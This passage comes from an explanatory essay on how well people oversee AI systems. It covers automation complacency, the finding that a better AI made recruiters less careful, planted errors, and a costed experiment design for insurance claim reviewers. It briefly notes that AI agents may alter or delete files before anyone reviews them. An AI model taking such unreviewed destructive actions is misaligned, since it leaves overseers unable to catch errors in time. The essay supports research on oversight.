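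Looking for a shape in an image is different from following an argument, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar drop in how accurately people detected malicious emails when those became rarer. A study of recruiters suggests that the quality of the AI also has a separate effect. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each, most of them with help from an AI system whose quality he varied. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he reports that recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one because they spent less time and effort on each CV. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

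*Flow-by-Flow* restates Lisanne Bainbridge's general point from the 1980s that automation leaves people with the tasks that least suit them, such as watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. One possible remedy is to plant occasional errors so that overseers keep finding some. Airports already do this by projecting images of fake weapons into real luggage scans. A proposal published by the HBS AI Institute would test small numbers of planted errors in AI-assisted work, but the idea still needs evidence that the benefit outweighs the time people lose on fake problems.

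No published study seems to test whether plain explanations hurt error detection more when errors are rare. They might, if an overseer who already expects every answer to be right takes a plain explanation as confirmation. Or rare errors might lower detection by the same amount however the explanation is worded. Experiments with many errors would then overstate detection rates but still rank the explanations correctly.

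### What a realistic test would need

In the insurance office, where overseers approve payments that an AI system has calculated, a test of plain wording would need working claims staff, their usual software and the real policy documents. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three groups, which would see the AI's answer with its original explanation, the answer with a plainer rewrite of the explanation, or only the answer. Without the third group, the researchers could find that one wording is better than the other without learning that both are worse than no explanation.

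A second editor should check that the two versions contain the same steps, figures and mistakes, and ordinary readers should check that the rewrite is easier to read.

The wrong answers should be real mistakes by the system that experts have identified, because invented ones may be too obvious. They should appear as often as in normal work, and the software must stop the payment if an overseer approves one. Experts would also have to check a good sample of the supposedly right answers, since an overseer who flags an undiscovered error has not raised a false alarm.

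Every group should have the same total time for the same batch of claims. A fixed limit for each claim would be simpler, but it would hide one of the main benefits of plain wording, that readers can save time on easy claims and spend it on hard ones.

The researchers would then report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each group. The difficulty is the number of judgements this takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group must judge about this many wrong answers:

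n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For detection rates of 60% and 70%:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

Only wrong answers count towards the 353, so the total depends heavily on how rare they are.

| Answers that are wrong | Judgements per group | Judgements for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 706 | 2,118 |
| 10% | 3,530 | 10,590 |
| 2% | 17,650 | 52,950 |

At one minute per claim, each group's 17,650 judgements would take about 294 hours, and all three groups would take nearly 900. This explains why researchers usually show people so many errors. A test of this size would be expensive for a university laboratory but not for a large insurer, whose staff make that many decisions anyway. Spread over several weeks, it would add little to their work beyond the planted errors.

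These figures are too optimistic because they treat every judgement as independent. Suppose each overseer judges 200 claims, four of them wrong, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The required number then rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, to about 23,000 judgements, or 115 people, per group. Detecting a difference of five points instead of ten would take roughly four times as many.

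The many judgments of right answers add less precision than the same number of independent judgments would, because they come from only 115 people per group. If each person judges 196 right answers and the correlation is again 0.1, the test could detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 14%, but would probably miss a rise to 11%.

A cheaper plan is to start with a version in which half the answers are wrong, and run the full test only if the two wordings give different results. But finding no difference in the first stage would not rule out a difference when errors are rare.

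This design suits overseers who check finished answers one at a time. It would need changes for AI agents, which take a series of actions and may alter or delete files before anyone looks. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides the oversight of agents into setting limits before the work starts, watching during it, and working out afterwards what happened. Someone watching an agent has to notice a bad step in time to stop it, so a test of this kind of oversight would also have to record how long overseers took to catch each error.
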